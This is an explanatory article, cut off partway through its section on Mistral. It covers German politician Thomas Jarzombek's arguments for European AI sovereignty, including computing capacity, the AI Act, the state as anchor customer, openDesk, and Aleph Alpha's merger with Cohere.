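# Thomas Jarzombek on European AI sovereignty, computing power and homegrown AI companies

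## Who is Thomas Jarzombek, and how did he come to this argument?

Thomas Jarzombek is a German politician from the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU). Since May 2025 he has been one of two Parliamentary State Secretaries at the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS). He argues that Europe has regulated artificial intelligence without building enough of it, and that it needs its own AI models, data centres and suppliers. He repeated this in a radio interview in September 2026, but much of the argument dates from 2023, when the CDU was in opposition and he was its parliamentary spokesman on research.

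### Career and office

Jarzombek was born in Düsseldorf in 1973. According to his self-reported biography on the website of the Bundestag, the German parliament, he founded an IT consultancy in 1996, ran it until 2013 and kept a share in it until the end of 2017. He joined the Düsseldorf city council in 1999 and the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia in 2005, and has been a member of the Bundestag since 2009. From 2014 to 2018 he was digital policy spokesman for the CDU/CSU group, which the CDU forms with its Bavarian sister party. UnternehmerTUM's *Thomas Jarzombek*, a profile from a Munich start-up centre, lists that role, but the ministry's CV does not.

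Jarzombek then held two government posts, both until 2021, as federal coordinator for aerospace and as commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups at the economics ministry. The official CV, the BMDS's *Thomas Jarzombek*, lists their start dates as 2017 and 2018 respectively. An older CV, AHK Griechenland's *Thomas Jarzombek*, gives 11 April 2018 and 31 July 2019, and a local news report from the time, ddorf-aktuell's *Düsseldorf*, confirms the second date. Jarzombek's stated aim in that report was to open the digital market further to start-ups and mid-sized firms.

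Members of the far-right AfD asked in a parliamentary question what the new commissioner was for. The German government replied in *Stärkung der Bereiche Mittelstand und Digitales im Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2019) that he would work on financing, regulation and the state's role as a buyer of technology. The last item became a regular part of his later politics under the name "anchor customer", meaning a large, reliable buyer, often the state, whose orders let a young supplier grow.

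After the CDU lost power in 2021 he became the group's spokesman for education and research, and on 6 May 2025 he took up his present post as parliamentary state secretary. The office has less power than its title suggests. According to the BMDS's *Parliamentary State Secretaries*, the minister decides which tasks to hand over, and on those tasks the state secretary may represent the minister in the Bundestag, in the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states) and in government meetings. He has no seat in the cabinet, and his office ends when the minister's does, as parliament's research service explained in *Auswirkungen des Verlusts des Bundestagsmandats auf Bundesminister und Parlamentarische Staatssekretäre* (2013). Much of the job is answering other members of parliament. Parliamentary state secretaries have long handled most oral questions, according to *Parlamentarische Staatssekretäre*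 (2022), a chapter of the Bundestag's data handbook. Some of those who backed the post's creation in 1967 wanted it to train future ministers. By August 2022, 35 of the 307 people who had held the post had become ministers.

Jarzombek can therefore explain and defend the digital ministry's policy, and presumably influence it, but his minister, Karsten Wildberger, makes the decisions. For the same reason, a statement by Wildberger is not evidence of what Jarzombek thinks.

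### Models, chips and sovereignty

An AI model is the trained program behind a system such as a chatbot. Developers train it on very large amounts of data, and the biggest models, which many people call foundation models, can then be used for many purposes. Training and running these models takes computing power, or compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the more of these a developer has, the larger the model it can train.

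Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, its companies and its citizens to choose, control and replace the digital technology they depend on. Germany and France agreed on an official definition on 17 June 2026. The BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026) gives it as the "capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies". The two governments add that this must happen in an independent, self-determined and secure way, and that a state, an administration or a company should keep the final say over its own processes.

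Six dimensions fill this out, each with its own criteria:

- the power to enforce one's own rules, for instance by using providers whose top holding company sits in the EU;
- the skill to design, deploy and use the technology;
- economic value creation inside Europe;
- protection of sensitive data;
- the possibility of changing supplier within reasonable time and cost;
- resilient infrastructure, including computing capacity for AI.

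The wording is flexible. Strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, requirements rise with the risk of the application, and suppliers from "trusted international partner" states can qualify under certain conditions. The paper does not cover defence, is not legally binding, obliges no member state to invest and sets no conditions on what private companies buy. It is addressed mainly to the European Commission and the other member states, whose coming legislation Berlin and Paris hope to shape. The announcement includes statements from Wildberger and his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, but none from Jarzombek.

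Three years earlier, his parliamentary group, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, had offered a more demanding definition in its position paper of 4 July 2023, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft* (2023). The paper defines "technical sovereignty" as making one's own decisions about the use of AI, keeping control of one's data, and having the infrastructure, know-how and resources to develop and offer one's own AI, so by this definition a country that only chooses well among foreign products is not sovereign.

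### The demands of 2023

The position paper is a resolution of the whole group and names no individual author, so it shows what Jarzombek's side wanted while he was research spokesman, but the wording may not be his. According to the paper, foundation models are changing how people build every other AI system. The United States had several providers of these models, while Europe had one competitive model, according to many experts whom the paper does not name. If that continued, Europe would become heavily dependent on American technology. Training such models takes GPUs, so providing them came first.

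The group thought it hardly possible to build a completely new computing site, with its own buildings, power supply, data connections and cooling, in a realistic time. It therefore recommended that Germany extend its existing supercomputers at the research centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching near Munich. The largest GPU installation on the group's list, at Jülich, had 3,744 GPUs. The group also said that start-ups, smaller firms and open-source developers should get their own access, without complicated applications or competition with other users for computing time.

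Under the anchor-customer idea, the state would hold competitions and award development contracts for products that did not yet exist. It had done this for small launch rockets and quantum technology in the previous parliamentary term. Jarzombek was aerospace coordinator for most of that term, so he had seen the method firsthand.

On 19 September 2023 the group turned the paper into parliamentary motion 20/8414, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2023). The committee report on it, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024), lists nine demands. The first is computing capacity and the second is separate access for start-ups. These are followed by a strategy for open-source AI, the state as anchor customer, and help for university spin-offs.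 Two more concern experimental hardware: a cluster of neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, and the integration of quantum computers into supercomputers. The last two are AI systems on the state's own servers for federal offices and schools, and more effort to recruit researchers.

All nine were subject to the condition that the government act within the available budget. Opposition motions often include such a line, but it fit awkwardly with this one's main complaint, that Germany had too few very expensive machines.

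Jarzombek's present argument combines regulation and building, which his group handled in separate motions. The nine demands do not mention regulation. The group addressed the EU's AI Act in motion 20/7583, whose title, according to a Bundestag plenary record, calls on Germany to help shape the regulation in a way friendly to innovation.

### The hearing of May 2024

The Bundestag first debated motion 20/8414 on 28 September 2023 and referred it to the research committee, with five other committees advising. Jarzombek became the CDU/CSU's rapporteur, the member who handles a motion for his party in committee. After half a year in which little happened, the CDU/CSU group invoked a rule of procedure to force a progress report, and the committee agreed to hear experts. When the hearing opened on 15 May 2024, Jarzombek complained that he had never had to use that rule in his time in the Bundestag,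 and that this was nothing to be proud of.

According to the transcript, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), Jarzombek spent his three turns mostly on practical matters. He asked Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI industry association, how far start-ups could actually use the public supercomputers, and whether the state was acting as an anchor customer. Bienert said that a research ministry scheme to open the machines to business was slow and laborious. He added that OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project, had produced a first small language model, but late, because the Jülich computer was not available. He did not yet see the state acting as a customer for model development at all.

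In his second turn, Jarzombek pressed further on how start-ups could actually get access to these computers and whether there were any examples. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the start-up association knew of no start-up using them, but said her information might be out of date. Bienert said the firms he knew had little choice but to rent from American cloud services. Jarzombek also asked what had become of LEAM, the industry association's plan for a large European AI computing centre (the transcript has "Lärm", German for "noise"). Bienert replied that LEAM was meant to give start-ups this kind of infrastructure, with vouchers to help them pay for it, and that budget cuts had more or less stopped all of it. Earlier in the hearing, he had told a member of another party that the economics ministry had commissioned the 260-page concept, but that his association was then told there was no money.

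Jarzombek's other interest was schools. He twice asked Kristian Kersting, a computer scientist at TU Darmstadt, about a "Schul-GPT", a chatbot for schools. He noted that several federal states had used ChatGPT and then found that the conditions had suddenly changed. Kersting had made a prototype by retraining an existing model, but lacked the infrastructure to run it for schools. Jarzombek also asked him about how long funding applications take. Kersting thought the usual procedures were too slow for the field and compared his centre's roughly 700 GPUs with 10,000 at Meta.

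Bienert told the committee that the EU had focused mainly on regulation for four years while American companies extended their lead. That was the sharpest version of the complaint now associated with Jarzombek, who did not raise the AI Act.

Bienert and Büttner-Thiel spoke for industries that stood to gain from the motion, and Kersting said he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. But witnesses with no obvious commercial stake also wanted more hardware. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg called state infrastructure open to start-ups, companies and universities very sensible, though she would have preferred a European strategy to a German one, given the sums involved.

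The objections concerned the motion's remedy, including its first demand, to build on existing supercomputers. Boris Hollas of the Dresden University of Applied Sciences warned that training one large language model would occupy a research supercomputer for weeks and leave doctoral students unable to work. He favoured a separate machine, built with European partners in a country with cheaper electricity. He also doubted that research institutes could give companies the tailored services that commercial cloud providers sell. Bienert, who supported the motion, also called for dedicated AI supercomputers and regarded opening up existing ones as a stopgap.

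Wolfgang Nagel of TU Dresden went further and questioned whether demand for giant machines would last five years. He expected researchers to download large open models and refine them with specialist knowledge on medium-sized systems. Half of the five years have now passed, and his doubt about demand looks wrong so far, since the EU is planning AI gigafactories of around 100,000 GPUs each. His prediction about researchers has more support, because Kersting's school chatbot was developed that way.

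### Rejection, and a change of roles

On 12 June 2024 the research committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The three governing parties, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP, voted for rejection, as did two small left-wing groups, Die Linke and BSW. The CDU/CSU voted against rejection and the AfD abstained. All five advising committees also recommended rejection, though the AfD joined the majority in the budget and digital committees, and BSW sided with the CDU/CSU in the interior committee.

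According to the Bundestag report, the parties' reasons differed more than their votes. The SPD pointed out that federal investment in AI had grown from 85 million euros in 2020 to over 400 million, and asked how the CDU/CSU proposed to pay for more. It also concluded from the hearing that smaller centres mattered as well as supercomputers. The Greens said the text lacked a European perspective and recalled that only half of the five billion euros earmarked for AI under the previous, CDU-led government had been spent on it. The FDP found nothing new in the text and put its hopes in private capital. BSW asked how sovereignty could be reconciled with the foreign cooperation it said Germany urgently needed. The Franco-German paper answered that question two years later with its "trusted partners". The AfD objected to the very idea of an anchor customer.

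The CDU/CSU said the hearing had confirmed that its measures were right, which was only partly true. Most of the experts agreed with the party group that computing power was scarce and procedures were slow, but few thought the existing supercomputers could meet the demand.

Eleven months later Jarzombek was in government. His party now shares power with the SPD, whose members had asked where the money would come from, and the proviso about available budget funds now constrains his own side. Some of the 2023 programme now appears in official language. The Franco-German paper includes computing infrastructure for AI and a "toolbox for strategic public procurement", but it commits nobody to spending on either. In any area Wildberger has assigned to him, members of parliament can now ask Jarzombek the questions he once asked Bienert about how many start-ups get to use the public machines and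 what the state buys from them.

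## Why does he say Europe needs powerful AI models of its own?

Jarzombek made the current version of this argument in an interview with the public radio station WDR 5, which the news agency dpa reported on 15 September 2026 (*Staatssekretär*, Ostfriesen-Zeitung). More and more German politicians were then calling for international regulation of AI, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Politiker fordern internationale Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), and Jarzombek began with the debate about AI's dangers. He said the United States and China were obviously the players in that debate, while Europe was "something between moderator and playing field" solely because it has no models as powerful as theirs.

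A moderator can steer a discussion between others, while a playing field is only where others compete. Jarzombek therefore grants Europe some role, but not one in which the others need its consent.

He then said that the EU had created very complicated rules with the AI Act, and that these had not led AI developers to come to Europe. This criticism is independent of his claim that models bring influence, which could be true even if regulation had nothing to do with Europe's lack of them.

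Jarzombek did not call for a particular European model in the remarks dpa reported, but his minister, Wildberger, has. In an interview with the business daily Handelsblatt, Wildberger called for a European "frontier model", one that matches the world's best, according to osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model*. He wanted a structure that could support itself without permanent state aid. He did not rule out government help with the first computing capacity, which he would treat as a matter of national security.

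The Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 30-1* (2026), a digital ministry speech from March 2026, argues that if Germany regulates away every risk in advance, others will set the standards and German values will have no chance of shaping them. The interview only implies this reason.

### Influence without a model

The AI Act is evidence against the first claim, because Europe wrote it without having a leading model. The Act binds every provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, so an American company cannot offer its best model to Europeans without meeting European conditions. For the most capable general-purpose models, these include assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

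Jarzombek gave another counterexample in the Bundestag's digital committee on 12 November 2025, when he called ASML an important asset for sovereignty, according to the transcript, *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025). This Dutch company is the world's leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without them. A country or a union can evidently matter in AI by controlling something else that the players need.

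Still, the EU can keep a model off its market, but it cannot make a company sell one there, and it has little say over a model that a laboratory in California trains and uses only in-house. The threat of exclusion is also weaker when European firms have no equally good substitute, because they would lose the product. A strong European model would make the AI Act easier to enforce, so regulating AI and building it are less opposed than the interview suggests.

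Influence may also be moving away from states altogether. On 3 December 2026, the ZDF talk show *Maybrit Illner* discussed how dangerous the power of tech billionaires is, according to Viply's *ZDF-Talkshow "Maybrit Illner"* (2026). Jarzombek and Karl Lauterbach, a former SPD health minister, clashed there over Europe's AI regulation. They agreed that the balance of power between states and tech giants is shifting massively, the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger reported in *Sicherheitsexpertin warnt bei Illner vor der Macht der Tech-Konzerne* (2026). If they are right, a powerful model from a European company would give influence first to that company, and to European governments only as far as they could direct it.

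### What has held Europe back

Jarzombek said that the AI Act had not drawn developers to Europe, a narrower claim than saying that it drove them away. Attracting developers was never the Act's main purpose.

The timing also suggests that the Act is not the main cause of the gap. In July 2023, his own parliamentary group already counted only one competitive European model against several American ones. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Companies may have held back in expectation of the law, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. But the Act also applies to developers based in California if they want European customers. If it puts European start-ups at a disadvantage, this is probably because their first customers are in the EU, while American start-ups can grow at home before they have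 to follow European rules.

The best evidence for his complaint about complexity comes from the state's own developers. In *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a public research institute in Berlin, studied federal projects that use large language models, the type of AI model behind chatbots. They found that project teams considered the legal rules on AI too complicated, and that the rules delayed development and required extensive legal expertise. Legal uncertainty also led teams to release less of their work for others to reuse. However, these were teams in the administration, not companies deciding where to settle.

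Business representatives make the same complaint more broadly. Bernhard Rohleder told Deutsche Welle that AI companies need less regulation and a government that acts as an anchor customer, as Kaufmann reported in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (2026). Rohleder heads Bitkom, an association of more than 2,200 digital companies that would benefit from both.

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) gave Deutsche Welle a different list. For Europe to become a real alternative to the United States, in its view, it needs:

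- significantly more investment capital;
- massive investment in data centres, energy supply and chip infrastructure;
- a single market that lets companies grow faster, with less fragmentation and more uniform rules;
- stronger demand for European products from local businesses and institutions.

The DFKI mentions regulation in one of the four points, where it asks for rules to be more uniform, not fewer. A German expert commission on competition and AI, the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, combined the two positions. Its *Abschlussbericht* calls for less bureaucracy, but also for risk capital, talent and infrastructure of Europe's own.

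Jarzombek accepts much of this. In the WDR interview he also criticised large companies for investing too little in European data centres, and he told the digital committee that the market would be too small unless Germany thought in fully European terms. None of these sources measures how much each factor contributed, but most list money, computing power and market size alongside regulation or ahead of it, and the LEAM computing centre failed over money. A simpler AI Act would probably help somewhat, but it would not produce a model that could compete with the American ones.

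### Riding the dragon

Jarzombek wants AI to have rules. In a November 2025 committee session, the AfD member Ruben Rupp asked him to choose between the AI Act and the US government's AI Action Plan, which Rupp praised for cutting bureaucracy and energy costs. Jarzombek did not choose one over the other. The ministry was working through the Digital Omnibus, the EU's package to simplify its digital laws, to make the AI Act less bureaucratic and more manageable. He also took the American plan and similar Chinese ones very seriously, and said that Europe had to become "faster, better and stronger".

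He then added, unprompted, that AI carries dangers and that people in the business well beyond Germany were now worried about the prospect of no regulation at all. He cited Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of today's AI methods, whom he called the most quoted AI researcher. Bengio warns of dangers up to and including superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and according to Jarzombek also offers tools for drawing red lines. Jarzombek said he was firmly convinced that the technology must not run completely uncontrolled. He called himself an optimist but said people had to be careful about whether they could really ride the dragon they were building.

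He did not tell the committee which red lines he would draw or which parts of the AI Act he would keep. This omission matters because some of the Act serves the purpose he praised. Its duties for the most capable models target large-scale risks, and Bengio helped draft the code of practice that spells out those duties. Someone who takes Bengio's warnings seriously has reason to defend them and look for cuts elsewhere, such as in overlapping paperwork for ordinary business software.

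The Commission's Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025, a week after the session, mostly follows that line. Its main relief is a delay for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties for these systems were originally due to start in August 2026. The proposal would postpone them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

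Germany also needs a national law to set which authorities supervise all this. The cabinet approved a draft on 11 February 2026, as Friedrich explained in *KI-MIG decided*, and Wildberger promised "a lean AI oversight structure" without a bloated bureaucracy. Seven months later, Jarzombek still described the European rules as very complicated.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a simpler reason to want European models. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The stated concern was national security, and experts consider both models particularly good at finding software weaknesses, Kaufmann reported. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled the models worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top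 models*). About two weeks later the US Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

The German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, concluded that Germany had to help shape the technology. Otherwise, he said, "you could very quickly end up among the victims".

The interruption was short, and American customers lost access too because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. But European companies now know that a decision in Washington can immediately take away such a tool, and that European law cannot overturn it. The AI Act did not help in this case. The order also supports Jarzombek's point about players, with the correction that legal power over the developer was what mattered. Washington had that power because Anthropic is an American company, and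 a European government would have it only over a developer based in Europe.

Jarzombek did not mention the June order in the September remarks that dpa reported, although it would have supported his argument better than his complaint that the AI Act had attracted nobody.

A European model would remove only part of the risk, because a European developer that trains its models on American chips still depends on deliveries that Washington can stop. Wachsmann and colleagues cite a Bitkom survey in which 49 per cent of companies said they were strongly dependent on imported semiconductors and 34 per cent said they were somewhat dependent. For AI, the figures were 20 and 47 per cent.

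### Owning a model and running one

Anthropic could switch its models off because it runs them itself and customers reach them over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer instead publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what the model answers, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. An order to the developer can't disable copies that people have already downloaded.

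Most of the federal projects that Wachsmann and colleagues examined work this way. The researchers surveyed the projects, interviewed staff and judged the results against the official goals of being able to switch products, shape them and influence suppliers. They found the risk to digital sovereignty manageable for three technical reasons. The models mostly run on the administration's own hardware. Replacing a model takes low to moderate effort, or staff already have several good enough ones to choose from. No outside supplier is essential for running or developing the applications.

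The study is good evidence against the idea that a state must own a model to use AI safely, but its scope is limited. The researchers collected their data in early 2025, when the systems only supported employees, so a failure would not have stopped an authority from functioning. They expect that to change as use spreads. They did not assess cloud infrastructure, and they note that civil servants also use AI tools that their employers do not provide. The study also does not cover private companies, which Jarzombek considers the main point. He told the digital committee that sovereignty can never be understood from the perspective of the state and its administration alone.

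Users who run someone else's model also remain partly dependent on others. They keep the current version but have no right to the next one, and the developer can stop publishing or change the licence. They usually know little about the training data. They can adjust the model with further training, but they need skilled staff to do it, and they have to import replacement chips.

The same distinction applies to a Chinese open-weight model. If a German authority runs the model on its own servers, without outside connections, its data do not go to China and Beijing cannot turn the model off. But the authority still gets whatever the developer trained into the model, which can include answers that follow Chinese censorship on subjects such as Taiwan, and possibly hidden faults that are hard to find by testing. The authority can reduce these risks by using the model for harmless tasks and checking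 its output. Jarzombek did not discuss open-weight models in the committee session or in the reported parts of the interview.

Jarzombek's own measure of success suggests that foreign models would not satisfy him, even if they ran on European machines. When Sonja Lemke of Die Linke asked in committee how the government would know that it had strengthened digital sovereignty, he answered that European products should have better shares of the central markets. A ministry that runs an American or Chinese model on its own machines may be quite safe, but it does not increase those shares. Under Rohleder's more lenient definition, a country is sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide freely where to get the rest.

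Wachsmann and colleagues do not see running foreign models as a lasting solution either. The federal projects rely mainly on non-European models, and developers' understanding of "open source" in AI is changing. They therefore recommend examining whether to develop an open model based on European norms and values, and building it if the findings are favourable. The European Commission launched a project of this kind, OpenEuroLLM, in February 2025. According to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, it is meant to cover all official EU languages and comply with the AI Act.

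A model that can reliably summarise files and draft letters would meet the administration's needs. Making Europe a player in Jarzombek's sense would require a model that matches the best American and Chinese ones, which would cost far more.

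## How does he want European AI companies to grow, and how have Aleph Alpha and Mistral fared?

Jarzombek thinks European technology companies will become large if enough customers buy from them. He explained this most fully while answering questions in the Bundestag's digital committee on 12 November 2025, six days before a European summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. He never presented his ideas as a programme, but they fit together. He wants companies and the state to order more from European suppliers, competition law to stop large American companies from shutting those suppliers out, and Europe to hold on to the firms it will need later.

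### Who decides what to buy

Thomas Pauls, a member of Jarzombek's parliamentary group, asked how Europe could produce a Microsoft of its own. According to the Bundestag transcript, Jarzombek replied that Germany alone needed a much broader base of buyers, and that industry had to be a bigger part of it. He called the state's role as anchor customer an important item in the coalition agreement, but said it would not be enough.

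Jarzombek had the impression that top managers often talk about sovereignty, but that it counts for less when their companies buy something. The day before the session, someone had told him that their product ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. When he asked why, he heard that somebody on the technical side had decided it. He concluded that top management should make such choices.

The story is believable, since engineers tend to choose the cloud they already know. But even a careful board may still choose Azure. If a European service costs more or does less, the buyer bears the whole disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to other European firms. Jarzombek offered only persuasion, with no subsidy or obligation that would change this calculation. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models is probably a better argument for boards than anything he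 told the committee, because losing a tool overnight directly hurts the company using it.

He made a similar appeal in a commentary for Handelsblatt, cited here from an undated English summary, osna.fm's *Germany Urges Industry to Invest in AI to Avoid Falling Behind*. In its translation, Jarzombek wrote that industry was now deciding "whether the data centers are controlled from Redmond or Lübbenau". Microsoft is based in Redmond, and the Schwarz Group, the retailer behind Lidl and Kaufland, is building a large data centre in Lübbenau, a small town in Brandenburg. The government's contributions, as osna.fm lists them, are a digital platform for permits, a hub for AI start-ups, a digital identity wallet and the AI gigafactories, which may all help suppliers but don't include orders. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported that in September 2026 Jarzombek was still asking industry to create demand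 by placing orders.

### openDesk

The best test of the state as a buyer is openDesk, a package of open-source office programs that can replace Microsoft's. Eight companies supply the components, coordinated by the state-owned Centre for Digital Sovereignty (ZenDiS). Jarzombek told the committee that openDesk had a six-figure number of users in the public sector and had recently won the International Criminal Court as a customer. Germany's public sector employs more than five million people, so any six-figure number is less than a fifth of them.

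His ministry had adopted openDesk as one of its first measures. He thought it could not tell other authorities to use software it avoided itself. He compared this with the bill for Microsoft licences, which comes to nine figures a year. He said the state must not build "fig leaves" by keeping ZenDiS as an excuse while pursuing the alternative half-heartedly.

The difficulty is getting these products from public offices into the wider market. Several federal states had wanted to become co-owners of ZenDiS since 2022, which would let them order from it without a tender. EU law allows authorities to buy directly from a company they jointly control, but only if it does more than 80 per cent of its work for its owners. Jarzombek said that a company wholly in public hands would probably not be the one to bring these products to industry, but that the eight suppliers could sell to businesses directly.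 He called reaching industry a personal concern and said that some instrument was needed for it, without naming one.

He was also cautious when asked about spending. Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens asked him for a yes or no on whether he would work to keep the federal states from spending their share of a special federal fund on Microsoft licences. Jarzombek said that this was up to the states and that his ministry was talking to them, in the hope of "good karma". He is right that the states decide, but the anchor-customer idea depends on many separate authorities making the same choice, and a state secretary in Berlin controls few of them.

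European policy has a similar gap. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, an overview for the news site netzpolitik.org, found that the EU's plans for sovereign clouds leave room for American companies and that its support for open source needs to be more binding.

### Monopolies and takeovers

Jarzombek's second concern was that customers may not have a free choice. He told the committee that a large American company was changing its server products more or less overnight so that all paths led into a single cloud. He did not name the company, but the two precedents he gave, the bundling of Internet Explorer and of Windows Media Player, are both Microsoft's. When a company bundles a second product with one that almost everyone has, rivals who sell only the second product lose their customers, however good their version is. AI companies face this too, because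 Microsoft can put an assistant into office software that its customers already use, and a young model developer cannot.

His remedy was the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restricts how the largest platforms use their market power. He wanted it to keep monopolies in one field from leading to new ones in another. The media player case shows why he might want a faster tool than ordinary competition law. In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft 497 million euros and made it offer a version of Windows without the player, but hardly anyone bought that version. The Digital Markets Act instead sets out in advance what a company may not do, but only for services that the Commission has designated. When Jarzombek spoke, it had not designated any cloud service, so the law did not yet cover his own example. On the day of the Berlin summit the Commission opened investigations into whether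 Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the law.

He was less precise about foreign takeovers. His example was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that cars need in large numbers. Like ASML, it came out of Philips, but Chinese investors bought it in 2017. In autumn 2025 a dispute between the Dutch government and Nexperia's Chinese owner interrupted deliveries to carmakers. Jarzombek agreed with the economics minister that buyers had relied too much on one supplier. His ministry had also argued for forecasting which technologies would be critical in ten years. The state could then improve the market for them, so that such businesses would not have to be sold outside the EU.

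He spoke about making sales to foreign buyers unnecessary and did not ask for a ban on them. Foreign ownership in itself does not seem to bother him. In the same answer he welcomed the new chip plants around Dresden, including those of the American company GlobalFoundries and of ESMC, an offshoot of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He apparently minds foreign companies building in Germany less than foreign takeovers of European ones.

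### Aleph Alpha's change of course

Jarzombek himself seems to have made no public statement on Aleph Alpha or its French competitor Mistral. He mentioned neither company in the committee session and did not discuss Chinese AI suppliers there. Applying his account to these companies therefore tests his ideas rather than reports his opinions.

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was for a time Germany's best hope for a leading model. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, wanted to develop advanced models in Germany that could compete globally (Lüber, 2024, *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base*). In November 2023 the company announced funding of more than 500 million dollars from investors including Bosch and the Schwarz Group. Only around 110 million euros of it was equity, and the rest was mainly research funding and purchase commitments. The purchase commitments are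 close to what Jarzombek recommends, which is for large German companies to promise orders to young German suppliers.

It did not produce a competitor to OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that by September 2024 Aleph Alpha still planned to develop language models, but they were no longer the centre of its business, and it was not trying to outperform OpenAI or Meta. Its new main product was PhariaAI, software that lets companies and authorities use AI models from Aleph Alpha or its rivals. Aleph Alpha released two models with it, each with seven billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published a few months later, has 671 billion. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to ability, but models this small were clearly not meant to compete with the best.

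Fortune saw Aleph Alpha as one of several start-ups that had changed course because a few rich companies increasingly controlled the field. This points to a weakness in Jarzombek's account. A customer that orders software to summarise files pays for that software and perhaps for a small model. Training a leading model costs far more, and the developer has to spend the money before it knows whether anyone will buy the result. Orders can keep a supplier alive and even make it profitable, but to build a leading model it also needs investors who are prepared to lose very large sums.

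Aleph Alpha still makes models. On 3 October 2026, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported on "Kolibri", a specialised language model for public administration and industry. By then, Aleph Alpha had agreed to merge with a larger foreign company.

### The merger with Cohere

In April 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that sells mainly to companies and governments, published a plan to join forces with Aleph Alpha. A few days later a digital ministry speech, the Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr* (2026), presented the plan as evidence that German support for European models was working. The speech stated its ambition as "We don't just use AI, we build it." Wildberger said that a global AI champion would emerge.

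The two companies signed the binding agreement on 16 September 2026. According to Cohere, the combined business will have:

- the name Cohere worldwide;
- headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto;
- a research centre at Aleph Alpha's present office in Heidelberg;
- more than 1,000 employees;
- Ilhan Scheer, now one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, as chief operating officer.

The Schwarz Group is contributing 500 million euros to the deal. The companies still needed regulatory approval when they signed. In their press release, they promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" (Cohere, 2026).

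Some of these safeguards became clearer on 26 November. The German state will take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro and receive special rights with it, according to *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (Knauth, 2026), which draws on dpa material. The finance ministry has approved this step, and the government is also considering a larger stake. A spokesman for the digital ministry said Cohere would commit to making Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there.

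These are mostly promises about where the company will employ people and spend money. The spokesman's list includes no right to block a later sale of Cohere, to keep Aleph Alpha's technology in Germany if the company breaks its promises, or to guarantee German customers access to the models in a crisis. Knauth describes the special rights as extensive, so they may cover some of this. If they do not, the state has paid one euro for assurances like those governments usually get when a foreign buyer takes over a well-known company.

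### Is it still a homegrown company?

The companies call it a combination, but Knauth calls it a de facto takeover of Aleph Alpha. The name and the relative size of the two businesses support Knauth's description. Since Canada is outside the EU, what Jarzombek regretted about Nexperia, taken literally, is also happening to Aleph Alpha. A European firm in an important technology is passing to an owner in a third country.

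The comparison has limits. Canada is an ally, and the buyer is promising to build up research in Germany, much as TSMC is doing with chips near Dresden. The deal also protects German customers against some of the risk that the June order exposed. Washington could not bar foreigners from a Canadian company's model simply by ordering an American developer to do so. Cohere's technology is also designed to work without the big American data-centre operators, though it still needs American chips.

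Jarzombek measures success by whether European products gain a larger share of the main markets. Cohere may sell more in Germany than Aleph Alpha ever did, but it is unclear whether a model developed in Toronto and adapted in Heidelberg counts as European. The result is fairly described as German-Canadian rather than homegrown, though Cohere could perhaps qualify as a supplier from a trusted partner country under the Franco-German definition of June 2026.

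Aleph Alpha had German industrial backers, public-sector customers and the government's goodwill, and still chose to merge with a larger company abroad. The two companies argue that they are stronger together, and that may be why. But if German demand had been as large as Jarzombek would like, Aleph Alpha would have had less reason to give up its independence.

### Mistral

Mistral has come closest to the kind of European company Jarzombek describes. Former researchers from Google's DeepMind and from Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and it develops commercial and open-source language models, according to Glover's *Mistral AI*. Its chatbot, Le Chat, reached a million downloads in two weeks.

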